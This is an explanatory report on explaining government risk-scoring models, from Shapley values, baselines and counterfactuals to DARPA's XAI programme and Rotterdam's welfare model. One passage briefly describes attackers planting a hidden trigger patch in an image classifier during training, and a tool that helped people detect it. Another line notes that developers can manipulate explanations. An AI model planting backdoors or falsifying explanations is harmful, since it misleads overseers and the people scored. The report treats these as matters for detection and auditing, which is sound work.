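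For a counterfactual explanation, the software looks for the smallest change that would have brought the claim's score below 0.40. Without the income mismatch the claimant would have scored 0.16, and without the address change 0.34. Without the missed appointment she would have scored 0.50, and staff would still have checked her claim. So there are two true explanations of equal size, and the agency has to give her one or both. When variables have units, someone must also decide how to compare them, for example whether a £500 difference in income is a bigger change than three more months at an address.

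Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual explanation by entering the altered claim. An explanation that passes this check may still describe a change the claimant could not have made. For example, she can correct a wrong address record but can hardly undo an actual move. The ICO asks organisations to consider whether the model's inputs include anything a person could realistically alter.

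### How much it counted, and whether it changed the result

The Shapley value of the address change is 0.14. An official who subtracted that from 0.60 would get 0.46, which is above the threshold, and might wrongly tell the claimant that her move made no difference. Without the move, the model gives 0.34, which is below the threshold. Subtraction works for a points score because the points add up. In this model, the address change matters mainly in combination with the income mismatch, and the Shapley value is an average that includes cases without the mismatch.

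An attribution also does not depend on the threshold, so the Shapley values would be the same whatever score triggered a check. If staff checked only claims that scored 0.55 or more, removing any one of the three variables would spare the claimant a check, even the missed appointment, whose Shapley value is 0.05. If they checked every claim that scored 0.30 or more, removing the address change would no longer spare her the check.

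How much a variable counted and whether changing it would have changed the result are separate questions, and people reviewing a decision need different answers. A claimant who wants the check lifted needs to know what would have changed the result, which she could learn from the counterfactual that the EU's Court of Justice suggested. She may also need the list of variables that counted, so that she knows which records to check for mistakes. An official needs to know how much each variable counted to avoid counting the same variable twice. The reasons American lenders give for refusing credit also concern how much variables counted.

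If the law forbids the use of nationality, a judge will want to know whether the model used it at all, and may then have to decide whether the outcome would have been the same without it. Auditors ask how much each variable counts across thousands of claims, and they can rerun the model without a suspicious variable to see which claimants would no longer be selected for a check. A legislator who questions the cut-off is asking whether a different agency policy would have changed the result. With a threshold of 0.65, for example, this claimant would not have been checked.

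### Correlated variables and proxies

In the example, an absent variable meant "no". Age has no value that means "absent", and a model cannot run with a gap in its input. SHAP software usually fills the gap with values from other people's records and averages the resulting predictions. The marginal method draws those records regardless of what is known about the claimant, while the conditional method draws them from people who resemble her on the variables already present. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two methods agree only when the variables are independent of one another, which is rare in records about people.

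Suppose a model ignores age and gives a score of 0.40 to claimants who have recently moved and 0.10 to everyone else. Half of all claimants are under 25. Of these, 80% have recently moved, compared with 20% of older claimants. A 22-year-old who has recently moved scores 0.40, which is 0.15 above the average of 0.25. The marginal method attributes the whole 0.15 to the move and nothing to her age. The conditional method attributes about 0.10 to the move and 0.05 to her age, because young claimants are more likely to have recently moved.

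Neither answer is a mistake. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes the same contrast in general terms. The marginal method always gives zero credit to a variable the model does not use, while the conditional method can give that variable credit for the information it carries. One weakness of the marginal method is that it may run the model on people who could not exist, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years of contributions. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal method by default. An agency that never checked the setting is probably using the marginal method without knowing it.

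The choice between marginal and conditional methods matters most when someone alleges discrimination. The marginal method is the right one for finding out whether the formula contains nationality, although checking the list of variables is quicker and more certain. But a marginal value of zero for nationality is no evidence either way on whether address history is standing in for it. A conditional value can reveal that link, but it depends on how well the software estimates relationships between variables. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two packages for computing conditional values provide no reliable margins of error for them, and proposes a way to calculate margins of error for a variable's overall importance. Error rates by group are still a more direct test, because they show what happened to people and do not depend on how the software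 divides credit among variables.

Correlation also makes the lists unstable. When two variables carry nearly the same information, the model may rely on either, and which one can depend on the random number used to start training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report in *The Attribution Impossibility* that retraining can change the order of importance in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. In their example, a credit model uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 retrained versions, SHAP can rank income first in about half and the debt ratio first in the rest, so the main reason given to a refused applicant would depend on the random number.

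The paper is a preprint by independent researchers and deserves some caution. Its 68% figure concerns rankings of overall importance, not the share of individual explanations that would change. Its proof that a ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once applies to correlated variables that are otherwise interchangeable, so "coin flip" is too strong a description of most real pairs. The paper proposes training 25 or more models, averaging their SHAP values and reporting ties where variables are interchangeable. This produces a stable list, but the list describes a family of models, only one of which scored the claimant.

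The way an agency records a variable can change the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which grouping ages into bands and retraining the classifier changed SHAP's importance scores. Agencies routinely group ages this way for reasons unrelated to explanation.

### The choice of baseline

Every Shapley value measures a difference from a starting point called the baseline. In the worked example, the baseline was a claim with none of the three characteristics. Suppose the agency runs the model only on claims that already have an income mismatch, and its analysts take such a claim as the baseline. The model and the claim being explained are the same as before, but the output now starts at 0.30, so only 0.30 is left to explain. The income mismatch, previously the most important variable by far, now gets zero, while the address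 change gets 0.23 and the missed appointment gets 0.07.

Both sets of numbers are correct, but they are based on different comparisons. The income mismatch counted most when the claimant was compared with someone who has a clean record, but it did not distinguish her at all from others who have a mismatch. American lenders make the same choice when they pick a comparison group for their reasons. A court that receives a list of variables without its baseline can't tell which comparison was used. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist under which anyone who publishes attributions would report the baseline and how absent variables were treated.

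Testing may not be able to identify the best version. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values on five datasets, including real financial transactions, with two types of model. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they know the practical setting but also have a commercial interest in it.

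One test of faithfulness removes variables in order of stated importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. If the list is faithful, the first few removals should have a large effect. Another test puts the variables back in the same order and measures how quickly certainty returns. A separate test changes the inputs slightly to see whether the explanation stays roughly the same.

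No version did best on every test. Replacing absent variables with zeros gave the best result when variables were removed. When variables were put back, the best version was one that compares the case only with records that had a particular kind of outcome, but it was also the least stable under small changes. An agency could therefore pick the test that suits its preferred explanation. Removal tests are also limited because they run the model on incomplete or artificial cases, and its behaviour on those may not show how it handles real ones.

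### When methods disagree

People who use explanation methods at work often see them disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal.

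The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset held seven variables about 4,937 criminal defendants whom COMPAS had scored. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave some defendants rankings with a negative correlation, meaning variables near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement tended to be greater on a credit dataset with 20 variables. It was also at least as great for the neural network as for a logistic regression.

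Some of the disagreement between methods is less alarming than it sounds. Nearly all the interviewees said that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable, because LIME reports the weights of a fitted regression and SHAP divides up a prediction. Four of the six methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. These methods are of little use for boosted trees, whose output changes in jumps, so there is less evidence about the models that best suit administrative records. Disagreement about direction is harder to excuse, because a lender cannot send an applicant one list in which bankruptcy counts for him and another in which it counts against him.

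Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they resolved such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, participants either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know. They often picked KernelSHAP when comparing the pairs. An agency's use of the most popular method is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are right.

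Researchers have since tried to use agreement between methods as evidence. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool that shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME results side by side. On German credit data, the three methods showed similar patterns for loan length, loan amount and the state of the applicant's current account, and the paper treats this agreement as a sign that the result is not a quirk of one technique. It is some evidence of that, but TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate Shapley values, so agreement between those two adds little.

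*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. If this works by making the model simpler near each case, the explanations may well become more trustworthy. An agency would still have to show that they had, because agreement it has trained for is no longer independent support. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, since each follows from its own assumptions. That is true of attributions in general, but there is only one right answer when a claimant asks whether a corrected address would have spared her a check.

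Developers can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so an oversight body that sees only the explanation has to trust whoever produced it.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Shapley values can mislead even when they are calculated perfectly. Suppose a model assigns a risk of 0.20 to every claimant whose income the agency has verified. Among the others, it assigns 0.10 to those with a long claims history and 0.50 to those without. All four combinations are equally common, so the average is 0.25. For a claimant with a verified income and a long history, the history is irrelevant, because she would score 0.20 with or without it.

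The output, averaged over any missing variables, is 0.25 when the software is given neither variable, 0.20 when it is given only her verified income, and 0.15 when it is given only her long history. Verified income lowers the output by 0.05 when added first and raises it by 0.05 when added second, so its Shapley value is zero. The irrelevant history has a Shapley value of −0.05. Anyone who read these values as importance would wrongly conclude that her history mattered and her verified income did not.

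The computer scientists Marques-Silva and Huang drew attention to failures of this kind, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives more examples. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that such failures occur even in models whose variables are all yes-or-no. The proof does not show how often an agency would encounter such a model. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) defends Shapley's formula and attributes the failures to the averages that SHAP uses to score each group of variables. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes different scores that avoid the known failures. If those scores hold up, agencies could keep the method but would have to replace the version that most of them can download today.

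In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a broader result about methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to the variables always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable's number depends only on its own function.

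In a model with a single variable, the attribution doesn't show how a small change in that variable would affect the prediction. If the claimant's prediction is 0.60 and the average is 0.25, completeness forces the attribution to be 0.35, whether a small increase in the variable would raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. The argument is harder to make with more variables, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that it still holds. For any attribution and any behaviour near the claimant, a sufficiently flexible class of models includes one with both.

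They turn this into a statement about what someone can learn. Imagine an analyst who sees only the attribution and must decide whether raising a variable would raise or lower the prediction. Call her rate of correct answers when it would raise it the sensitivity, and her rate when it would lower it the specificity. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than she could do by tossing a coin. The rates are worst cases over all the models in the class, so the theorem does not imply that every SHAP value is useless. It also leaves out linear models, for which the usual methods give the right answer, and variables that take only a few values, such as those in the worked example. It does apply to a neural network that uses income, age or days since a move.

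Flexible models might still behave well in practice, so the researchers ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of them tables with named variables. They trained ten neural networks on each, picked 20 cases, and compared the explanations with what happened when they changed a variable. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the area immediately around a case, including LIME, did much better on some of the tables but failed on others. The results are good evidence of the kind of error to expect, but weaker evidence of its size in a benefits model, because the networks were small and the experiments did not include boosted trees.

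Later papers do not always report the theorem accurately. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is plainly wrong, since SHAP satisfies both. The actual lesson is more useful to a government. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first stating what someone wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. If the output cannot change too abruptly, the chance of detecting that a model is sensitive to one variable after n runs is

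1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where δ is how far the variable may move, ε is the size of change that matters and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With L = 1, a 5% movement and a 1% change in the output, five runs give a better than 90% chance. For ten variables moving together, the researchers put the figure at roughly 20,000 runs, which is still feasible for an agency with its own copy of the model.

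Boosted trees break the rule about abrupt changes because their output moves in steps. These steps happen at cut-offs stored in the trees, so anyone who has the model can test one value between each pair of neighbouring cut-offs for a variable. The results show exactly whether changing that variable alone would have changed the prediction, without relying on an attribution. An agency that buys only scores may not be able to run these tests.

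### Should governments use only models that people can read?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks agencies should avoid having to explain black boxes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that such explanations cannot be completely faithful to the model. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, the agency could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can identify the people affected.

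Rudin's main example is COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the system of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal record. A model that imitates another can reproduce its scores while using different variables, which is the proxy problem again, with serious public consequences.

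She also makes a practical argument for using a short list of rules. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information for each person. If staff have an independent 1% chance of getting each entry wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. With a short list of rules, the person being assessed could spot the mistake. A judge could also see that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and would know to consider it separately.

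The argument about faithfulness is strongest against methods such as LIME, which replace the model with an imitation. It is weaker against counterfactuals, such as "With a correct address, this claim would have scored 0.34." Such a statement covers only a tiny part of what the model does, but it can be completely true, and the agency can confirm it by running the model. Rudin might answer that a claimant needs more than one such fact, because a few true statements about a model can still give a misleading picture of it.

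Most of the dispute is about accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that better predictions necessarily require less readable models, at least for tables of meaningful variables. She reports that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms they tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The team gained far more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and correcting them. A readable model can therefore be more accurate than a black box that nobody could debug.

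This evidence is suggestive, but much of it comes from projects Rudin took part in, and her case rests partly on her never having met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. COMPAS is also a fairly easy benchmark. A short list of rules can match this one commercial product, but that is little evidence of how the list would compare with a well-built set of boosted trees on the same records. Krishna and colleagues assume the opposite, that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate, but they do not test this. The two positions are partly compatible, because Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision and limits her strongest claim to structured data.

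Small differences in accuracy can also matter when a government scores many people. The Universal Credit Advances model handles about a million requests a year, so one percentage point of accuracy is about 10,000 requests. A single accuracy figure does not show how much losing that point would matter. Honest claimants whom a more accurate model would have left alone would have reason to object to the readable one. But the loss would hardly matter if the extra accuracy came mostly from predicting which claims staff had chosen to investigate in the past.

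Like Busuioc, the ICO leans towards Rudin's view. It advises organisations that process social or demographic data to prioritise an interpretable model and avoid black boxes, but it accepts that opaque systems are likely to be the most effective for classifying images, recognising speech or finding anomalies in video. A model can be easy to read and still be unreliable, as Idaho's budget formula was.

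The ICO also describes a practice in banking and insurance that could settle the matter case by case. Some firms use a readable model for decisions about customers and train a black box "challenger" on the same data for comparison. A benefits agency could do this before choosing a model, testing both on claims not used to train either one and counting separately the honest people each would flag and the errors each would miss. If the readable model were two points less accurate, officials could present that figure to a legislature and debate whether the extra accuracy justified using a model nobody could read.

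## Do the explanations researchers build help the people who have to judge a system?

An explanation can accurately describe how a model works and still be useless to the person who receives it. Idaho's notices set out the whole budget calculation, but some of the people who depended on the notices could not read them. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give people a task and compare how well they do it with and without the explanation. Researchers have designed explanation methods far more often than they have made such comparisons.

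### Explanations for engineers

The computer scientists Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued in *Explainable AI* that most researchers in their own field were building explanations for themselves instead of the intended users. They expected many explanations to fail if the experts who understand a model best also decide what counts as a good explanation of it.

They admitted that their evidence was thin. They reviewed 22 papers on a workshop's reading list and judged 17 to be on topic. Only one of the 17 described a method based on studies of how people explain things to each other. Fourteen presented something that could have been tested on people, and the researchers used data from human experiments in four of those.

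The paper's summary of psychological research is more useful today than its survey. When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. A claimant who asks why her payment is on hold may be wondering why her sister's went through. People also expect to hear one or two causes, not a complete list, and they tend to prefer a simple explanation even when a more complicated one is more likely to be true. This preference is a risk for governments because a short, familiar reason may satisfy a claimant even if it doesn't describe what the model did, but the EU's Court of Justice requires an account of what the company "actually applied".

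For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations to learn who was using explanations in practice. Around 20 were data scientists, mainly in technology and finance, whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The others came from companies and non-profits, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI, a body that develops good practice for the industry.

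Most of the explanations went to the engineers who worked on the models. The engineers used them to find faults, for example by checking whether the most influential variables made sense. Engineers were the readers in five of the eight uses that the researchers describe in detail, including counterfactual explanations for a model concerning access to Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. In the other three, the readers were loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None of the eight supplied explanations to borrowers or patients.

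The organisations evaluated all eight uses with mathematical criteria. For the loan officers, the criterion was completeness, so the numbers only had to add up to the right total. A list of numbers can pass that test without helping a loan officer make a better decision.

Organisations had practical reasons for not showing explanations to the public. It was hard to find counterfactuals with software that could happen in real life, and some kinds of explanation might let an outsider reconstruct private data. Explanations also often conflicted with what experts believed, partly because models pick up correlations with no causal basis. Some organisations therefore had experts check each explanation before users saw it. This can catch nonsense but may also remove the explanations an oversight body most needs to see, because if a fraud model relies on something absurd, a faithful explanation of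 it will look wrong to any experienced official.

These interviews are about seven years old and covered few, if any, government agencies, so they are a poor guide to what agencies do now. Some of the same researchers then tried to involve other audiences by holding a one-day workshop where legal scholars and policymakers met academics and industry experts. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes the workshop and notes that few people had tried to start such conversations.

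Researchers have since run much larger experiments with users, so the 2017 criticism no longer applies to the whole field, though it still applies to most of it.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, made the best-known attempt to put users first when it began a four-year programme in May 2017. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the programme aimed to help end users understand AI systems, trust them when appropriate, and manage them effectively. End users here are people who rely on a system's output to do their jobs, such as an intelligence analyst whose software recommends items to examine more closely, or an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission.

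The equivalent in a benefits office is the official who handles the claim. The claimant does not use the system, so the programme's results are a weaker guide to what would help her.

DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems. Universities such as Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon led some of them, and companies such as Raytheon BBN led others. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results.

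The builders had three broad options. They could modify a neural network so that it learned concepts people recognise or generated reasons along with its answers. They could use a model with a more readable structure, or they could treat an existing model as a black box and infer a simpler one from its behaviour, as LIME does.

DARPA probably spent tens of millions of dollars on the programme, judging from two partial figures. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists $11.09 million for the 2017 financial year, when the programme started. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the eleven teams, valued its four-year contract at nearly $8 million.

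The Naval Research Laboratory gave the teams a template for the first round of experiments. Participants would do a task with an AI system that explained all its decisions, then with versions of the same system that gave partial explanations or none. A further comparison used a state-of-the-art system that could not explain its decisions. This design lets researchers separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of using a different model.

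The template also separated several kinds of success. Evaluators could rate an explanation against set criteria and ask users whether they were satisfied with it. They could also test whether users could predict what the system would do in a new situation, did the task better, and knew when not to trust the system. Satisfaction alone is a poor measure because a user can like an explanation without learning anything from it.

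About 12,700 people took part over the programme. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them through an experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 did one on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Turek, the programme's second manager, reports in the presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)* that users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter. They were more useful when the system was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. They could also hinder people, because interpreting them took mental effort.

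Turek gives no effect sizes for these lessons. The only report he cites for them dates from May 2019, midway through the programme, so the lessons may not reflect the later experiments.

In one study of professionals, Rutgers University researchers worked with GE Healthcare on software that looks for a collapsed lung in medical images. To explain a decision, the software selected the earlier images that would best teach a radiologist why it had reached that answer. The radiologists were better at predicting the software's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. That skill could help an auditor find where a model will fail, but the result does not show that patients received better diagnoses.

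A Carnegie Mellon project came closer to an auditor's work, because its users were judging whether a system was sound rather than whether to accept one of its answers. Attackers can corrupt an image classifier during training so that a hidden trigger, such as a small coloured patch, makes it give a wrong answer. The researchers built a tool that helped people detect this kind of tampering. As of September 2020, people using the tool performed better than the automated detectors of the time did alone.

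Some results went against DARPA's assumption that more explainable models would tend to be less accurate. Researchers at Berkeley used an explanation method to check whether the evidence behind a prediction matched the evidence the classifier had relied on in training, and corrected some predictions as a result. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird photographs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. This broadly matches Rudin's experience that interpreting a model helps its builders improve it.

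Other parts of the programme fell short. The psychology team hoped to build a computational model of explanation and test it against the experiments, but produced only descriptive models. The managers also dropped a plan to test the later systems on two common problems, because they expected to learn more from a wider range. That may have been sensible, but it left the programme without a fair way to rank its methods. One team compared four combinations of explanations and found no clear winner. Another found that people formed wildly wrong ideas of how an AI system worked and were slow to give them up.

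The programme ended in 2021. Its managers and its chief evaluator concluded in a retrospective account that no universal solution existed, because different users need different explanations. They wanted better-established measures of whether an explanation works, and thought computer scientists would need more help from psychologists to develop them. They also credited the programme with stimulating research and laying a foundation for later work. They had reason to judge their own programme favourably, which makes their admissions about measurement more convincing.

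The results apply only partly to government. The test problems Gunning and Aha describe include the strategy game StarCraft II, simulated driving, videos of people cooking, and questions about pictures. None resembles a table of benefit claims with named variables. The general lessons about effort and difficulty may well hold for a benefits official, but nothing in the programme shows whether a list of Shapley values would help her decide a claim.

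### How many explanations get a test on people?

DARPA's experiments were unusual because few papers on explainable AI report testing it with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase suggesting that people had taken part in testing, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three researchers read each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found an evaluation with people in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

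The figure is almost certainly too low. The researchers did not read the other 18,001 papers, so they would have missed any experiment that an abstract left out or described in different words. Their published search terms match "user" followed by "test", "trial" or "interview", but not by "study", even though "user study" is a very common name for such an experiment. The total also includes papers that may only have applied an existing method and had no new explanation to test.

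Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine tests out of every ten, the share would reach only 7%. But they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences that found evaluations with users in one paper in five. Another survey they cite found user tests in eight of 25 papers on explaining systems that learn by trial and error. They report that Miller and colleagues' 2017 scan found no such tests, although its results table shows four among the on-topic papers. The share clearly depends on which papers one counts, and "fewer than 1%" is a poor summary of the range. Still, in all these surveys, most papers did not include a test on people.

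Some of those papers don't need a test with people. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues about the limits of Shapley values doesn't depend on how people respond to it, and Miller and colleagues accept that early work can use other kinds of test. The 237 relevant papers whose abstracts did mention human testing are more troubling, because 109 of them, or 46%, contained no evaluation with people. In some cases the researchers had only trained a system on human feedback or compared its output with labels that people had written.

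The tests that did take place were often weak. In 13 of the 128 papers, the researchers did not report how many people took part. Many used students in place of doctors, pilots or security specialists, and some used only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the system explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously bad one. An agency could get a good result from either method without learning whether claimants can find a mistake.

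In 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined how researchers test explainable AI. *Key Takeaways from “Putting Explainable AI to the Test”* covers papers on recommendation systems, which suggest items such as films or products. The reviewers found five approaches: case studies, comparisons with other systems, adjustments to a system's settings, surveys, and evaluations of a system in operation.

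Researchers strongly favoured what CSET calls tests of correctness over tests of effectiveness. A test of correctness checks whether a system meets its designers' specification. For a benefits model, an analyst might confirm that the Shapley values add up as they should. A test of effectiveness checks whether the explanation achieves its purpose, for instance whether claimants who received it were more likely to correct a wrong address. The review does not show how agencies evaluate their own models, and a film recommendation has much lower stakes than a benefit claim. Even so, a government that buys an explanation tool based on published research will probably find much more evidence that the tool meets its specification than that it helps anyone.

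### Better decisions or just more agreement?

Explanations can make an official's decisions more accurate and still make her worse at checking the model. The results below come from an invented experiment in which she decides 100 claims with advice from a model that is right about 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 claims): she agrees | 60 | 76 |
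| Model wrong (20 claims): she overrules it | 10 | 1 |
| Her correct decisions out of 100 | 70 | 77 |

With explanations, she gets seven more claims right, which would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But she now catches only one of the model's 20 mistakes, down from 10, and she would have got 80 claims right by accepting every answer without looking at the file. If her agency employs her to catch the model's mistakes, the explanations have almost stopped her from doing so.

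Some experiments have found that people accept a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely. DARPA's participants, however, benefited most from explanations when the system was wrong.

Both findings could be true, depending on whether the explanation exposes the mistake. An official who reads "income mismatch, 0.31" has nothing to check. If she reads that the mismatch comes from a tax record with a different date of birth, she can see that the record may belong to someone else.

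A good experiment would therefore report how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. It would also include a group that works without AI. The template Gunning and Aha describe has no such group, so an experiment that followed it exactly could show that explanations improved a system, but not that people did better with the system than without it.

Fraud decisions are also hard to study because the right answer may be unknown. An official who wrongly refuses an advance may never find out. Researchers could use old claims that a full investigation or an appeal has since settled, but these are unlikely to be typical.

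There is very little evidence of this kind about officials, judges, lawyers or auditors. DARPA concentrated on analysts and operators, and the radiologists in the Rutgers study are a rare case of professionals judging a system in their own field. Many of the researchers in Suh and colleagues' sample did not disclose their participants' expertise or workplaces, so some participants may be officials, but nobody can draw conclusions about officials from those papers. Results from students or online workers may not apply to these groups. A judge, for example, has legal training, hears from both sides and has more time than someone paid by the task.

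Each of these groups would need a different test. Researchers could give claimants an explanation based on a record that contains a deliberate mistake and see how many find it. They could give judges two systems, one of which uses a forbidden variable, and see whether the explanations help the judges identify it. For auditors, researchers could adapt the Carnegie Mellon experiment by replacing the corrupted image classifier with a defective benefits model.

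The Universal Credit Advances model shows why governments should test explanations before giving them to officials. The Department for Work and Pensions hides the model's scores from its staff to prevent bias, and an explanation would remove that protection. It might help an official notice that a record is wrong, or it might persuade her that the claimant is dishonest before she has opened the file. The department could compare the two effects by showing explanations to randomly selected staff.

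### From a technical list to an account

Part of the problem is that the output of an explanation method itself needs explaining. For the earlier example with three variables, software might report the Shapley values as *inc_mis* 0.31, *addr_chg* 0.14 and *appt_miss* 0.05, with a base value of 0.10. The engineer who built the model can use this list to look for faults, but a claimant or a judge needs someone to turn it into an account of how each variable affected the result.

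That person has to find out what each variable means. The label *addr_chg* could refer to a move in the past month or in the past year, and it might also cover cases where a clerk only corrected a misspelt street name. Explanation software works from the column of numbers, so it can't determine which meaning is right. The definition is in the agency's documentation, if it kept any, or in the memory of whoever prepared the data.

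A Shapley value also does not show that the agency was entitled to use the variable. A lawyer has to identify the power that lets the agency compare a claim with tax records for this purpose. Someone who knows the benefit has to explain why a missed appointment is relevant to whether a claim contains an error. This applies to every variable, however little it contributed. The missed appointment contributed only 0.05 in this example, but using it would still be unlawful if the agency had no right to do so.

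Someone also has to choose the comparison group, because the income mismatch counts most when the claim is compared with a clean record and not at all when it is compared with other claims that have a mismatch. Miller and colleagues' point about contrast helps with this choice, since the right comparison depends on what the person is asking. If the claimant wants to know why officials checked her claim and not a neighbour's that also has an income mismatch, only a comparison with other claims that have a mismatch can answer her question.

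The agency could then write: "We do not check claims for an income difference alone. We checked yours because you had also changed your address in the past year and missed an appointment. Without the change of address, we would not have checked it." Each sentence is true of the example if *addr_chg* covers the past year, and a claimant who has not moved would know what to dispute. The letter would still need to name the source of each record and the agency's legal power to use it. Before sending it to everyone, the agency could test the letter on a few hundred claimants whose address records are known to be wrong and count how many write back to correct them.

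## What has come to light when government models were examined variable by variable?

Anyone who obtains a model can test how it treats thousands of people, whereas a letter to a claimant covers only one decision. Journalists and campaigners have done this, to varying degrees, with welfare systems in the Netherlands and France. Like the Universal Credit Advances model, these systems select people for checks, and an official makes the decision about money.

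### Rotterdam: a complex model with 315 variables

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and re-examines some of their cases every year. From 2017 it used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, that gave each recipient a risk score between 0 and 1. In an average year, officials investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some had to produce bank statements or proof of address, and others had home visits where investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

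The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) analysed Rotterdam's model with the magazine Wired. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how they did it. The model consisted of 500 boosted trees with up to nine questions each, so nobody could have worked out a score by hand. The reporters needed nearly two years to obtain it. They sent freedom of information requests across Europe and contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam gave them this much access.

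The city first released the source code, its own evaluations and a list of the variables with their relative importance. After months of negotiation, it handed over the finished model, which the reporters could run. It refused to release the training records on privacy grounds and sent a web page of charts instead. The page's code contained the real records, without names, and the city later said that including them was a mistake. The records did not show who had committed fraud.

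Some faults were visible before anyone ran the model. The variables included caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance. About 20 variables concerned language, and one of these held numerical codes for 265 languages. Many recipients had the code 0, and they were over-represented among the high scores. The city admitted it did not understand this code, so it could not have explained the code's effect.

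The reporters then measured the effect of each variable in two ways. First they compared groups in the training records, such as men and women, to see whether the same share of each fell in the highest-scoring tenth:

P(high score | woman) = P(high score | man)

A gap between the two shares could come from gender or from anything that tends to go with it, such as age. So the reporters also made two copies of the records, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and ran the model on both. Only gender differed between the copies, so any gap in the results was the effect of that variable. The two comparisons differ roughly as conditional and marginal Shapley values do, except that the reporters could count people above a threshold instead of dividing up a score.

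The two tests gave very different results for parents. Parents were overrepresented in the top tenth by a factor of almost 1.7, but by only 1.09 when the reporters set the number of children to one for everybody and changed nothing else. Most of the gap therefore came from variables that correlate with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

Gender showed the opposite pattern. Women scored about 0.01 higher than men on average, but almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, because women's other characteristics partly offset its effect. That difference made women 1.25 times as likely as men to reach the threshold in the second test. On those averages, switching off the gender variable would have left women scoring slightly lower than men.

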